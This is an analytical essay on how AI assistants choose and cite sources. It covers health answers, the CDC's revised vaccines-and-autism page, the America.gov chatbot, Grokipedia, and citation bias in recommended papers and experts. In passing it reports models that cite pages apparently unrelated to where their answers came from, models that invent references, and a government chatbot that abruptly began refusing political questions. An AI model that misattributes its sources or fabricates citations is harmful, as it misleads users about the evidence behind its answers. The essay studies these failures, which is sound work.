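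HealthBench includes scoring guides in which doctors set out what a good answer to each question should include or avoid. GPT-4.1, which agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with one another, used these guides to grade the overviews. The overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Most of the lost accuracy points were for omissions, and the doctors wrote the guides with longer answers in mind, so the low scores partly reflect brevity. The worst result, which brevity doesn't excuse, came where doctors had named specific false or dangerous claims to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews made at least one. The overviews did much better on emergencies, referring people to care with suitable urgency 94.9% of the time.

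Accuracy was almost unrelated to grounding (a correlation of 0.01 between the support rate and the combined score for accuracy and completeness). Overviews without sources scored about as well as those with them. The model may have answered largely from its training and found pages to cite afterwards, as in the experiments on unfaithful citations, or it may have learned from the cited pages during training. Either way, the Cleveland Clinic doesn't control an answer that cites it, and the link is weak evidence that the reader is getting the clinic's advice.

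### ChatGPT's health sources

For *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources*, Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues (2026) put 100 common health questions to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro on 11 January 2026. They followed each question with a request for sources with links, then sorted the 615 working sources by type of organisation.

| Type of organisation | Share of sources |
|---|---|
| Hospitals and other medical institutions | 30.6% |
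| Government | 19.3% |
| Commercial health sites | 12.4% |
| Small practices and clinics | 11.9% |
| Encyclopedias | 10.7% |
| Professional associations | 8.6% |
| Peer-reviewed journals | 5.7% |
| News | 0.8% |

The headline finding is that over 75% of the sources came from established institutions. That figure includes Wikipedia, the most-cited source, and falls to 65% without it. Wikipedia is established, but it has no medical staff and lets almost anyone edit it, so its authority is of a different kind from a hospital's. The commercial category includes Healthline (17 citations) and WebMD (13), but also one citation each to the official sites for Tylenol, Benadryl and Listerine, whose makers have an obvious interest in which remedies people choose.

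Ten of the 248 organisations supplied 52.8% of the citations, and Wikipedia, the Mayo Clinic and the Cleveland Clinic together supplied 30%. The NHS had 33 citations, about twice the CDC's 16, and the WHO had five. YouTube was not among the top ten, unlike in Google's overviews. One would expect this difference if Google's ownership of YouTube affected which sources its overviews cite, but the questions were different and ChatGPT may have less access to videos.

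The researchers also recorded signs people learn to look for on a health page. Only 7% of the sources named an author with credentials, and fewer than 30% mentioned a medical review. Commercial sites mentioned one 71.1% of the time and government pages only 13.4%. A company without a hospital's reputation has more reason to advertise its checks. Pages with more of these features aren't necessarily better, which may be why Agnoli and colleagues found a very slight tendency for overviews to score worse when their sources had more signs of transparency. Jacques and colleagues examined only pages that ChatGPT cited, so they can't tell which features, if any, led ChatGPT to cite them.

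ChatGPT seems to have moved further towards official sources since then. Southern (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* that government health, research and regulator sites rose in its American citation rankings while explainer sites fell. Southern also reports that most answers to free users without an account involved no search. For those users, a higher citation ranking would have made little difference.

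### Measuring favour to the owner's sites

YouTube's rise from 11th place to first in Germany suggests that Google's overviews favour it, but a video site might suit AI answers for reasons unrelated to ownership. Comparing Google with rival assistants can help separate these explanations, because rivals have no financial reason to promote Google's sites. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison for three Chinese companies in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. In March 2026 they put 120 questions, about half in Chinese and half in English, to ten AI search systems and collected 17,211 citations. The questions covered products, technical matters, news and opinions, but not health, so the results concern the companies' general citation habits.

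They divided the share of an assistant's citations that went to its owner's sites by the share those same sites received on the other systems:

Owner multiple = owner's sites' share on its own assistant ÷ the same sites' share on rival systems

A multiple of 1 would mean that the assistant cites its owner's sites no more than its rivals do.

| Assistant and owner | Share going to the owner's sites | Implied share on rivals | Owner multiple |
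|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 24.4% | 1.8% | 13.7 |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 25.9% | 1.9% | 13.5 |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 14.2% | 2.3% | 6.3 |

This is a better measure than a raw share, because a useful site should do well on rival systems too. But the rivals include four systems from outside China: ChatGPT, Grok, Google's and Perplexity. Sites with Chinese titles made up about a quarter of the domains that the first three cited and half of those that Perplexity cited, compared with 37 to 96% on the Chinese systems. If the four also cite the Chinese companies' own sites less often, that lowers the baseline and inflates the multiples. In the extreme case, if they never cited a ByteDance site, Doubao's multiple against the five other Chinese systems alone would fall to about 7.5 if the researchers averaged the systems equally, or 4.6 if they pooled all the citations. Even then, Doubao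 would cite its owner's sites far more than its rivals do.

Wenxin's multiple depends heavily on one site, Baijiahao, which supplied 20% of its citations and which no other system cited. Baidu's remaining sites supplied 4.4% of Wenxin's citations, only about two and a half times their share of other systems' citations. Alibaba's assistant, Qwen, cited Baidu's main site more than any other, so rivals evidently don't avoid Baidu altogether.

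Rivals may avoid citing Baijiahao because they consider it unreliable, since a new user needs only a phone number to open an account and posts appear within minutes. Their crawlers may also be unable to reach it. If Baidu blocked them, part of the gap between Wenxin and its rivals would reflect Baidu's exclusive access rather than a preference for Baijiahao pages. Either way, posting on Baijiahao would help a publisher reach Wenxin's users but not those of rival assistants.

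Liu and colleagues don't give a multiple for Google. In their data, Perplexity, which Google doesn't own, also cited YouTube more than any other domain, at 3.7% of its citations, so YouTube would probably be prominent in AI answers whoever owned it. Semrush, another seller of search marketing software, tracked more than 230,000 prompts and found that Google's AI Mode clearly favoured Google's own domains. Together with the German figures, this makes it likely that Google's AI answers favour YouTube to some degree, though how much is unknown. Citation counts can't show whether anyone at Google intended this.

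In the same study, each assistant's 20 most-cited domains received between 20.5% (DeepSeek) and 70.8% (Wenxin) of its citations. The top 20 lists of any two systems had an average Jaccard index (the number of domains on both lists divided by the number on either) of 0.201, equivalent to six or seven shared domains. Pairs of one English and one Chinese system shared even fewer. A user's choice of assistant therefore largely determines which institutions they might see cited.

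### Wikipedia and Grokipedia

Wikipedia comes closer than most sites to being a common source for assistants outside China. It was ChatGPT's most-cited domain in the data from Liu and colleagues, though with only 3.2% of citations, and it came second to Reddit in *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in ChatGPT (November 2026)* (Ong, 2025), a ranking that Ahrefs keeps up to date. In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched the AI-written Grokipedia as an alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk called politically biased. Readers can suggest corrections to Grokipedia, but an AI system makes the editorial decisions rather than a community of editors (*Epistemic Substitution*, 2025).

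Ahrefs also counted AI citations to both encyclopedias. As of March 2026, Wikipedia had 24.9 million and Grokipedia had 356,200, a ratio of 70 to 1 (Law 2026, *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*). Wikipedia had five times as many pages in the count, so it received about 14 times as many citations per page. It also had an estimated 1,615 times as much traffic from search engines, so relative to that traffic, assistants cited Grokipedia about 23 times as often as Wikipedia. Grokipedia had so few readers of its own that assistants may have been the main way its content reached the public.

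Most citations of Grokipedia came from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Both belong to competitors of xAI, which owns Grokipedia, so owner favouritism can't explain these citations. The most interesting comparison would be how often xAI's own assistant, Grok, cites Grokipedia relative to other assistants, but Law's figures leave Grok out.

The Guardian drew wider attention to the issue in January 2026 when it tested GPT-5.2. According to Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia*, the model cited Grokipedia on a few contentious subjects, including the Iranian government's links to a telecommunications company and the work of British historian Richard Evans. Heise's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* adds that Grokipedia's content also appeared in Claude's answers. These examples show that assistants use Grokipedia on sensitive subjects where errors matter, but there are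 too few of them to show how often.

*What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared nearly all of Grokipedia with Wikipedia. It found that much of Grokipedia derived from Wikipedia, but that Grokipedia cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable or have blacklisted, including dozens of citations to sites such as the white supremacist forum Stormfront and the conspiracy site Infowars. An assistant that would never cite Stormfront directly could therefore pass on its claims by citing Grokipedia as an encyclopedia.

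Grokipedia also depends on a single company to keep it current. In August 2026, Masnick and Moody reported in *Grokipedia stories* that an investigation by the legal affairs site Lawfare had found that the encyclopedia effectively stopped processing corrections in April. User requests to add SpaceX's stock market flotation in June were still "in review". Updates later resumed, according to Monakhova's Russian news report, *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска*. In the meantime, an assistant could have cited an out-of-date page with nothing in the citation to warn the reader. Because so much of Grokipedia comes from Wikipedia, an answer that cites both may also appear to have two sources for a claim that has only one.

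## Vaccines and autism: when an official source changes its position

Until November 2025, an assistant answering a question about vaccines and autism didn't have to choose between the CDC and the medical societies, because they agreed. The CDC's page stated that studies had shown "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism". According to CNN, new text replaced it on 19 November. The first key point on the CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* page now reads "The claim 'vaccines do not cause autism' is not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies have not ruled out a role for infant vaccines. The second is that health authorities have ignored studies supporting a link.

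CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines* cites CDC officials as saying that political appointees at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the CDC's parent department, devised the change. The appointees did not consult the CDC's specialists, who had reviewed all earlier changes to the page. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, later said that he had personally ordered the change.

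The page still has the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism", now with an asterisk. According to a footnote, the heading remains because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee, Bill Cassidy, a doctor who had backed Kennedy's appointment. The page therefore contains both a claim and its retraction, and an AI search system that retrieves only a short extract could get either one.

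### The evidence and the government's reasons

HHS argues that the CDC never had enough evidence to say flatly that no vaccine is linked to autism. It bases its case on the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure the quality and objectivity of the information they publish. It does not claim that a new study has proved a link.

The argument is strongest for vaccines that children receive in their first year. Four official reviews between 1991 and 2021 looked for evidence on autism and the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Each found either no data or too little to accept or reject a link. An assistant would overstate the evidence if it told a parent that researchers had studied every childhood vaccine thoroughly.

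The argument is much weaker for the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, where the theory began with a fraudulent 1998 study that has since been retracted. HHS acknowledges on the page that official reviews found strong evidence of no association. The president of the American Academy of Pediatrics counts more than 40 high-quality studies of vaccines and autism, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising the advocacy group Voices for Vaccines, mentions an MMR study of more than 650,000 children and a 2025 WHO review, neither of which found a link.

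HHS objects that the MMR studies are observational, so they can't prove causation and might miss a small group of vulnerable children. No study could remove that doubt completely because, as Alison Singer of the Autism Science Foundation told CNN, science can't show that one thing does not cause another. But a large study can put an upper limit on the size of any effect it missed.

Suppose researchers follow 650,000 children, 95% of them vaccinated, and 1% of each group turn out to have autism. That makes 6,175 cases among the vaccinated children and 325 among the others. The ratio of the two rates is 1, and its margin of error is:

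95% range = 1 ×/÷ e^(1.96 × √(1/6,175 + 1/325)) ≈ 0.89 to 1.12

If the groups are otherwise comparable, this study makes a 20% increase in risk very unlikely but can't rule out a 5% increase. "Not ruled out" can describe a small effect that remains possible after such a study or a large one that was possible before anyone did the research.

The claim that authorities ignored studies supporting a link conflicts with HHS's own account further down the page, which describes reviewers considering such studies and rejecting them as too weak. The Institute of Medicine discounted the one study that linked autism to the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine because the data came from a passive reporting system and included no unvaccinated children for comparison. The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality reviewed a study in which parents of newborns vaccinated against hepatitis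 B reported autism three times as often, and judged the evidence insufficient.

HHS also points to aluminium, which some infant vaccines contain. It cites a large Danish study that found no increased risk of neurodevelopmental disorders, then picks out a result from the supplementary material, a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome per milligram of aluminium among children born between 2007 and 2018. A study with many subgroups will usually produce some "significant" results by chance. With 20 independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Asperger's figure could still be real, but it deserves less weight than the main finding.

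Kennedy's department promised its own investigation of the causes of autism. By August 2026, it had not produced evidence of a link with vaccines, according to *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026). The administration was already carrying out a presidential order on childhood vaccines.

### Whom Americans follow

The medical societies publicly disagreed with the CDC within days. The American Medical Association (AMA) said that decades of studies showed no link between vaccines and autism, and the Infectious Diseases Society of America called the change "reckless and harmful". Cassidy said that any statement that vaccines cause autism is wrong and irresponsible.

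On 21–24 November, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,006 American adults whose recommendation they would be more likely to accept if the AMA and the CDC disagreed about a vaccine's safety.

| Group | AMA | CDC | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 35% | 16% | 21% |
| Democrats | 43% | 18% | 8% |
| Independents and others | 31% | 18% | 23% |
| Republicans | 31% | 13% | 32% |

The AMA led by about two to one overall and was ahead among supporters of both parties. But another 27% of adults were unsure, so nearly half did not choose either body. Half of adults aged 65 and over chose the AMA and 13% chose the CDC, while among people under 30 the CDC was slightly ahead, by a margin that could be chance.

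Only 20% of respondents correctly identified the new statement as the one on the CDC's site, 19% thought the old one was still there, and half weren't sure. Most people evidently don't read the page, so if they learn of the new wording, it will often be from a doctor, a news story or an AI assistant. KFF, a health policy research group, found in 2026 that one in three adults had used AI chatbots for health advice.

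The wording affects people who read it. CIDRAP's *Words matter* describes an experiment published in *Science*, in which the psychologist Robert Böhm and colleagues had one group of American adults read the old CDC text, another read the new text, and a control group read neither. The 2,989 participants rated their agreement with statements about vaccines, science and government on a seven-point scale. Those who read the new text considered vaccines riskier, were less willing to get recommended ones, trusted the CDC less and were more inclined towards conspiracy-based reasoning. The effects were similar whatever the participants' politics.

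The experiment measured stated intentions after one reading, so it doesn't show how many parents would refuse a vaccine. But it does show that an institution's message can influence people even as it makes them trust the institution less. This is hard to reconcile with the Annenberg survey unless context matters. Annenberg's respondents knew that the AMA and the CDC disagreed in the scenario, whereas Böhm's participants read only one version of the CDC's text. Telling users about the disagreement may therefore matter as much as which institution an assistant cites, though neither study tested this.

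### What assistants did after the change

Angela Rasmussen, a virologist quoted by POZ, predicted that the revised page "will be cited as evidence". In the experiments with invented sources, models ranked government agencies above other sources, which gives some reason to expect AI assistants to cite the page this way. But there seems to be no good published test of how commercial assistants' answers on vaccines and autism changed after November 2025.

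Some tests show how assistants answered before the CDC changed its position. In Vaccines Today's *Vaccine information*, a researcher praises GPT-4 for answering that no credible scientific evidence linked vaccines to autism, but adds that around 10–15% of the models' health answers in the study were inaccurate. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* covers a February 2025 audit of five chatbots that included vaccine questions. Companies have since replaced those models, so any difference between these answers and today's could be due to the new models as easily as to the CDC's change.

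After the change, the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Health Incentives and Behavioral Economics asked ChatGPT about the measles vaccine to see whether it would give evidence-based answers or support scepticism (Ross, 2026, *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions*). A test like this can catch a bad answer, but one round of questions to one assistant can't measure the effect of the CDC's revision.

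Citation counts suggest that ChatGPT did not stop using the CDC. *ChatGPT's top five health sources are government and hospital* (2026), by BrightEdge, which sells search marketing software, gives the share of health prompts for which ChatGPT cited each domain in late August 2026. The CDC's share was 18%, behind the National Institutes of Health (NIH) at 43%, the NIH's patient site MedlinePlus at 33% and the Mayo Clinic at 27%. However, most health prompts have nothing to do with autism, and citing the CDC on food poisoning does not show trust in its vaccine page. An answer could also cite that page to criticise it.

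A proper test needs answers from before and after 19 November. Companies that track AI citations may have stored some, but researchers would need the full answers as well as the cited links. Comparing answers about vaccines and autism with answers about vaccine topics on which the CDC's advice had not changed would help separate the effect of the revision from that of a new model. Researchers should score whether each answer affirms a link between vaccines and autism, whether it presents the CDC's statement as fact or as the agency's position, and whether it mentions that other bodies disagree.

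Even without stored answers, researchers could give a current model the old and new versions of the page, each once with the CDC's name and once without it:

Effect of the CDC's name = (fall in "no link" answers with the name) − (fall without the name)

Suppose 98% of a model's answers reject a link between vaccines and autism, and the new text lowers that share to 80% when it carries the CDC's name but only to 92% when it doesn't. The name then accounts for 12 of the 18 points lost. The model's other sources would have to come from a fixed set, since each search might otherwise return different ones.

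The effect of web search would need a separate test. An assistant that answers from its training has learned from decades of text rejecting a link between vaccines and autism, so one revised page would probably change its answers little, but an assistant that searches could repeat the new wording the same day. Southern reported that most answers to free ChatGPT users without an account involve no search, so those users may have been less exposed to the change than people whose assistant looks up the latest guidance.

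### More citations to official sites

The question matters more if assistants rely increasingly on official sites. The rise in such sites that Southern reported in October 2026, based on data from Ahrefs, continued in the November update by Ong for three of the most-cited domains:

| Domain | Share of citations among the top 50 | Change in citations over the month | Different pages cited |
|---|---|---|---|
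| PubMed | 3.7% | +5% | 50,637 |
| PubMed Central | 3.1% | +7% | 35,819 |
| Food and Drug Administration (fda.gov) | 2.9% | +16% | 9,721 |

The shares would be smaller as a percentage of all citations, because the ranking counts only citations to the top 50 sites. Citation counts can also change a lot in a month. Reddit, by then second to Wikipedia, lost 32% of its citations over the same month.

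The three domains give the government different kinds of influence. A citation to NIH's PubMed or PubMed Central usually leads to somebody else's journal article, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes its own decisions and warnings. FDA pages also received, on average, about four times as many citations as PubMed pages (2.9 ÷ 9,721 against 3.7 ÷ 50,637). An official who rewrites one heavily cited FDA page could therefore affect more answers than a scientist who publishes another paper.

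Official sites may also be less independent of one another than they appear. The CDC, NIH and FDA are all part of HHS, so the same health secretary oversees all three. According to CBS News, the other health agencies' pages had not changed by the afternoon of 20 November, so an assistant that compared them with the CDC's page could have noticed the discrepancy. That check would fail if the department changed the other pages too.

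### America.gov, a chatbot limited to official sources

On 29 September 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot that promises "simple answers only from official government sources" and draws on more than 29,000 of them, according to *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026). Users can ask about passports or Social Security, or upload a letter from an agency, and get an answer with its sources. The site can't yet submit forms, but its developers plan to add this in 2027. It advises users to double-check important information and describes itself as politically neutral. Google is a technology partner, and the official who led the project said the developers had help from both Gemini and Grok.

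Favoring government sources makes sense for a passport renewal, because the government sets the rules and the fee, and a private website can only repeat them, correctly or not. Health is different because no agency decides whether a vaccine causes autism.

In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, the physician Céline Gounder describes asking the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics. She found that it got some things right and others wrong, and that its health answers cite agencies run by Kennedy, including the CDC. On the day of the launch, Kennedy had said that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor" and free them from "medical tyranny". A chatbot that cites Kennedy's own agencies is a poor example of an independent second opinion.

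Yet America.gov's chatbot contradicted President Trump on vaccines and grocery prices. Trump had said that the country required "72 jabs" for children. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that the chatbot answered that it did not, that the CDC issues guidance to clinicians, and that combination vaccines reduce the number of injections. The chatbot also used official price data to contradict Trump's claim that groceries had become much cheaper. That afternoon it refused to answer the grocery question, but by the evening it was answering such questions again.

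The news agency AFP found a similar change on elections, reported in The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). On the first day, the chatbot answered that federal assessments had not found enough fraud to change the outcome of the 2020 election. A day later it declined to answer, on the grounds that it doesn't comment on politics or analyse earlier elections. It still contradicted Trump's claim that inflation under President Biden had been the worst ever. AFP could not establish whether the administration had changed the chatbot's settings, and the White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information.

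The chatbot could contradict the president because government information comes from more than one source. Statisticians had already published the inflation figures, and election officials had published their assessments. An administration that dislikes an answer can change the chatbot to refuse the question, or change the page that the answer comes from. Users can see a refusal, and journalists noticed this one within a day. A revised page is harder to spot because the chatbot still gives a fluent answer with an official citation. The government had revised its autism page ten months before the chatbot launched, and a chatbot restricted to government sources can't cite the AMA's objection to the revision.

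### Three rules for an assistant

An assistant that searches the whole web has more choice. It could follow the official body, follow the balance of expert bodies, or weigh the studies itself. The table shows roughly what it would have said about vaccines and autism under each rule.

| Rule | Answer before the change | Answer after the change | Who can change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the official body | No link | A link is not ruled out | Whoever controls the official page |
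| Follow the balance of expert bodies | No link | No link, though the CDC now disagrees | The bodies, and whoever decides which ones count |
| Weigh the studies | No link for MMR, little direct evidence on some infant vaccines | The same | Researchers, and the company that builds the assistant |

One argument for following the official body is that a national health agency has specialist staff and disease data that few others can match. Another is legitimacy, since voters can remove the government that runs the CDC but not the managers of an AI company that overrules it. A third is that the rule is easy to check, because anyone can compare the answer with the official page.

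Deferring to official sources fails on autism because the CDC's vaccine pages kept the agency's name after the process for writing them changed. People had reason to trust those pages when the agency's specialists reviewed them. Political appointees wrote the new text without those specialists, so the agency's record is little evidence that the text is accurate. An assistant following this rule would have reversed its answer overnight without any new study to justify the change. It could limit the damage by attributing and dating the claim ("since November 2025, the CDC has stated that…"), but a user who asked whether vaccines cause autism would still not have a good answer.

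Following the balance of expert bodies guards against the capture of any one of them. Kennedy could order a change to the CDC's page, but had no such power over the AMA, the American Academy of Pediatrics or the WHO. How much protection this gives depends on how independent the bodies are. Suppose four societies reject a link, one agency affirms it, each is right 90% of the time, and both answers were equally likely beforehand. If their errors are independent, the odds against a link are:

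(0.9⁴ × 0.1) : (0.1⁴ × 0.9) = 729 : 1

If all four societies rely on the same review, they count as one source against the agency, and the odds are even. But if the agency's new statement is no more reliable than a coin toss, the odds are 9 to 1 in favor of the review, even though it is a single source. An assistant would therefore do better to check how each body reached its position than to count the bodies on each side.

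The real societies are somewhere between these extremes. The Annenberg Public Policy Center notes that the AMA and the CDC agreed for decades because they drew on the same research, much of it federally funded. They could therefore share a mistake. But the societies broke with the CDC immediately, which shows that they weren't merely copying it. The rule's other weakness is that someone has to decide who counts as an expert body, and a small group of campaigners can register an association with an impressive name.

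On this question the rule gives a sound overall answer but can lose detail. "No link" is a fair summary of the research, but it leaves out that there is much more evidence on MMR than on some infant vaccines. A parent who gets this answer and later finds the official reviews on the CDC's page may see the omission as concealment.

An assistant that weighs the studies itself could explain that difference. It could also notice that HHS accuses authorities of ignoring studies that, by its own account, reviewers examined. It could change its answer if a good study found a link, but no agency or society could change the assistant's conclusion just by issuing a statement. In principle this is the best of the three rules, because the other two use institutions as a substitute for the evidence.

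In practice the rule requires the assistant to judge evidence reliably, and several of the experiments above give reasons to doubt that it can. Models rated claims backed by impossible statistics as highly credible, and showing them the same table twice could outweigh a government source. HHS's use of the Danish study shows how a selective reader can find a worrying number in reassuring research, and an assistant answering a worried parent's leading question might do the same. Few users could check its reasoning. The rule also moves power from public bodies to the AI company, whose training determines what the assistant counts as good evidence. Another difficulty is that people may welcome an independent judge only while they expect it to agree with them, as Kennedy's praise for AI as a second opinion shows.

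On vaccines and autism, the safest default for an assistant seems to be to follow the balance of opinion among expert bodies, while checking that their statements go no further than the studies support. It should still defer to the official body on questions about that body's own rules, such as which vaccines the federal schedule recommends. A parent who asked about autism would then learn that large studies have found no link with MMR, and that researchers have studied some infant vaccines much less but have no good evidence that they cause autism. The answer would add that the CDC changed its wording in November 2025 on the health secretary's orders, and that the main medical societies reject the change.

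## Which scholars and papers models recommend

Before an assistant can weigh the evidence on vaccines or any other subject, it has to find the studies. Many researchers now ask language models which papers to cite or which experts to consult. The answers affect careers as well as beliefs, because universities and funders often use citation counts to judge academics.

Attention in science was already very unequal before language models. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described how eminent scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. He called this the Matthew effect, after a line in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have plenty. For papers, it means that highly cited work attracts more citations. This isn't always unfair, since the most-cited paper on a method is often the one that introduced it. But researchers also find papers through other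 papers' reference lists, so they are more likely to come across a well-known paper than an equally good one that few people have cited.

### References for real papers

To test whether models add to this effect, researchers hide a published paper's references, ask a model to suggest its own, and compare the two sets. *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2025) did this with GPT-4 and 166 machine learning papers from four leading conferences. The papers all appeared online after GPT-4's training data ended, so it couldn't have memorised their reference lists. GPT-4 received each paper's authors, abstract and introduction, and suggested a reference for each citation in the text. Among the suggested references that actually exist, the median citation count was 1,326 higher than among the papers' original references.

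Invented references complicate this comparison. About 36% of GPT-4's suggestions had no match in Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, so they had no citation counts to compare. If GPT-4 reproduces references to famous papers correctly and garbles obscure ones, leaving out the failures overstates how much it favors famous papers. Algaba and colleagues therefore also compared each real suggestion with the original reference in the same place, and the gap was still 1,257 citations. They also told GPT-4 which references didn't exist and asked for replacements. This raised the share of real references to about 87%, and the new ones had nearly the same characteristics as the rest. So the invented references probably don't explain much of the gap.

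Two later experiments covered more papers. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the abstracts and publication details of 10,000 journal articles from all fields. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed single sentences from 1,746 papers on language processing and had six models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, write replacements, each with the same number of citations as the original sentence.

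| | Machine learning | All fields | Language processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Six models |
| Authors' references | 3,066 | 274,951 | 132,913 |
| Suggestions matched to a real paper | 64% | 43% | 40–82% |
| Citation counts, against the authors' choices | Median 1,326 higher | Over 60% in the top 1% of their field and year, more than twice the authors' rate | Up to 4.5 times as high |
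| Age | Older | Same median year | Older, especially for critical citations |
| Team size | Two authors against three | Mostly 1–3 authors against 2–6 | Smaller |

Across all fields, up to about 30% of human authors' references were to the top 1% of papers, compared with the 1% expected if they had chosen at random. Among GPT-4o's suggestions, the share was roughly double. Its suggestions had more citations even when the researchers compared them with only the most-cited references in each author's list.

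The titles GPT-4o suggested matched the articles' subjects about as closely as the titles in the articles' own reference lists did. Only 9% of the suggestions that were real papers appeared in the article's own list, and 29% were also suggested for other articles. GPT-4o seems to suggest famous papers on the right subject.

It also favoured famous journals. *Cell*, *JAMA* and *Circulation* were among the ten journals it suggested most often but not among the authors' top ten, which included *PLOS ONE* and *Applied Physics Letters*. In the machine learning experiment, by contrast, GPT-4 chose venues similar to the authors'. A few conferences dominate that field, so there was less room for a difference.

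The disagreement about age may come from the choice of papers. The articles from all fields dated from 1999 to 2021, so GPT-4o could have learned about most of the work they cited. The language processing papers came out after the models' training ended, and a model that doesn't search can't suggest a paper that wasn't in its training data.

Liu and colleagues found that the models' preference for famous work also depends on why a paper cites something. When a citation supported the paper's own argument, GPT-5.1 suggested work with about 3.6 times as many citations as the work the paper actually cited. The gap was much smaller for critical citations, those to a rival method or a finding the paper disputed, and two models then suggested less-cited work than the authors chose. Authors tend to argue with recent, less-known papers, but the models' suggestions for critical citations were 1.6 to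 3.3 years older than the authors' choices. Training dates explain only part of this age gap, because it was still wider for critical citations than for others among references from before 2024, which all the models could have known.

The models were also less critical of the papers they cited. A judge model classed 11 to 17% of their citations as critical, compared with 19% of the authors'. When the original sentence was critical, the model's replacement was supportive 12.5 to 31% of the time. In one example, the authors cited a study showing that language models fail at a form of reasoning about other minds, and GPT-5.1 replaced it with a well-known paper suggesting that they succeed. Three human annotators saw the same shift in a sample of GPT-5.1's sentences. If researchers accepted such suggestions, an established paper could therefore gain endorsements as well as citations.

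Models most likely recommend much-cited papers because the titles and authors of these papers appear in thousands of reference lists, and so far more often in training data. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) predicts that models will invent fewer references to such papers for the same reason, and tests this on 100 suggestions from GPT-4.1. Shorter titles and author lists are also easier to reproduce correctly, which may explain why the recommended papers have smaller teams.

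GPT-5.1 still invented references, though less often than earlier models. Liu and colleagues couldn't match 29.5% of its suggestions to a database. They checked 100 of these and found that 21 were correct references that the matching had missed, 51 were real works with the wrong title, and 28 were invented. That implies that about 8% of GPT-5.1's suggestions were invented and another 15% had the wrong title. Newer models may do better, but the study tested GPT-5.1 working from memory, which is how people often use models.

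### Whether authors are a fair standard

A model's suggestion isn't necessarily worse because it differs from the authors' choice. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) finds that human reference lists systematically include papers that are not about the topic, such as the source of a piece of software. Authors also cite people they know. In the data from Liu and colleagues, 7 to 10% of the authors' citations were to themselves or a recent co-author, compared with 0.5 to 1.6% of the models', though the researchers could trace such connections for only about a quarter of the authors' citations. Authors cite some of these colleagues because they are the relevant experts, but probably cite others out of loyalty.

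A model's recommendations could therefore help good researchers who have few friends in the field but hurt those who have few citations. Young scientists usually have few of either, so the net effect on them is unclear.

### Asking for experts

Journalists, conference organisers and journal editors often need a person rather than a paper. Lisette Espín-Noboa, of the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, has co-written three audits of whom models name, all called *Whose Name Comes Up?*

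The first, by Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025), asked six small or mid-sized open models to recommend physicists and checked the answers against the publication records of the American Physical Society (APS). Most of the names belonged to real scientists. The models were less accurate when the request specified a field, a period or a career stage, and they consistently favoured senior physicists.

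Compared with the field's actual make-up, the lists were skewed in several ways:

| Characteristic | Result |
|---|---|
| Prominence | Highly cited and productive physicists over-represented |
| Gender | Mostly men, reproducing the field's existing imbalance |
| Perceived ethnicity | White scientists over-represented, Asian scientists under-represented |
| Country | Limited geographical range |

Unlike the other results, the gender result mostly reflects an imbalance that already existed in physics. The ethnic skew went beyond the field's own make-up, but this finding is less certain because the researchers inferred ethnicity from names, which software does less accurately for ethnicity than for gender. The APS is also an American society, so its records don't perfectly represent physics worldwide.

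Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026) repeated the exercise with 22 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's R1, twice a day for a month. Proprietary models named real physicists more reliably than open ones, but small models often did as well as large ones. Accuracy again fell when the person also had to meet a condition such as seniority. The test counted a name as correct if any physicist had it, so an invented physicist with a common name could pass.

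To compare a list with the field, Espín-Noboa and Méndez used a parity score:

Parity = 1 − ½ × (sum of the differences between each group's share of the list and its share of the field)

Suppose women make up 20% of a field and 10% of a list. The list's shares of women and men each differ from the field's by 0.1, so its parity score is 0.9, which looks high for a list with half the field's proportion of women. A list with equal numbers of women and men would score only 0.7, because it differs more from the field. The score measures how closely a list resembles the profession as it is, so it may not suit someone who wants a balanced conference panel.

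Users can ask for a different mix, but this can make the lists less accurate. Requests for a gender-balanced list of 100 physicists produced more women but fewer verifiable names. Lists of only women were the least accurate, while lists of only men stayed accurate. The models' training data probably contains less about women in physics, so the models run out of real names sooner. Making the output more random changed the names between answers but didn't make the lists more diverse.

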